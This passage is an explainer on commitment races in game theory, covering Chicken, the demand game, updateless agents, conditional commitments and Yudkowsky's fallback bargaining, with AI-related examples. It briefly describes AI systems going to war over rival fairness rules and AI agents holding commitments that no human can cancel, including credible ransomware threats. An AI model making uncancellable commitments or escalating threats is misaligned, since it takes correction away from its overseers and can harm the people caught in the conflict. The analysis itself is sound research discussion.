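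An agent counts as second here if she learns of the other's commitment, or works it out, before she makes her own, regardless of which commitment comes earlier in time. Committing before thinking very much can therefore be an advantage. If both agents do this, neither knows what the other has done, and both may throw out their steering wheels. With the payoffs above, going straight has the higher expected payoff for anyone more than about 95 percent sure that the other will swerve, so two drivers who are both that confident will crash.

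Even agents with good intentions could end up in this position. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. Years later they meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war. He thinks commitment races might be a serious problem.

DiGiovanni argues that committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones works only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy, or if others choose theirs in response to yours. You can't count on others to respond to your policy, because you deliberately chose it without responding to theirs, and they may have done the same. Having both sides be updateless doesn't help, because if each ignores what she learns about the other's demand, they are back to choosing at the same time without knowing what the other will do. DiGiovanni still expects fair demands to be more common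 than aggressive ones, since more people will accept them, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

Conditional commitments, such as FairBot's, solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chicken and the demand game are harder because, although both players want to avoid the worst result, they disagree about who should get the better share, and a promise to cooperate if the other does won't decide that. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also points out that players who make conditional commitments have to reveal their strategies or their code, which may be impractical.

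Better ways to commit can also make threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a hacker who locks up a victim's data. He is more likely to get his ransom if he can credibly commit to restoring the data once he is paid. Some commitments may be credible only if no human can cancel them. That is a reason to hand them over to AI agents, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct.

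Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when people disagree about what is fair. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, which might be worth 100 to each. It then lists fallbacks that are worse for both, but worse for itself than for the other side, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other. The two sides work down their lists until they find an outcome that both accept. Both get slightly less than they could have, but neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

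DiGiovanni objects that someone might refuse to take part. Suppose an aggressive agent expects a friendly one to back down. If they agree to use the fallbacks, the friendly agent has less to fear from a disagreement and may demand more, so the aggressive agent opts out. The friendly agent could promise to demand only what it would have demanded without the fallbacks, but the aggressive agent would find this hard to verify.

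### When being cleverer is a disadvantage

An agent who is good at predicting others can end up second in a commitment race without meaning to. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* includes a version of the demand game between a person and a program that can predict her. She reasons that the program will foresee whatever number she writes and choose its best reply, so she writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1. She can't predict the program in detail, but she only needs to know that it will choose its best reply to her number.

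The program would do better if it were known to write 5 whatever it foresaw, since she would then write 5 as well. An updateless agent is supposed to choose such a policy before taking its observations into account. But the program calculated her number rather than observing it, and a requirement to set aside observations doesn't automatically cover the results of calculations. An agent also can't work everything out before it commits, so it has to decide how long to think, and it may discover the other side's commitment while thinking.

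Refusing also works only if she expects it. If she is convinced that clever opponents always give way, she will write 9 whatever the program's policy is, and a program that insists on 5 gets nothing. A program that gives way slightly less than five ninths of the time averages about 0.55 against her and leaves her slightly worse off than if she had written 5.
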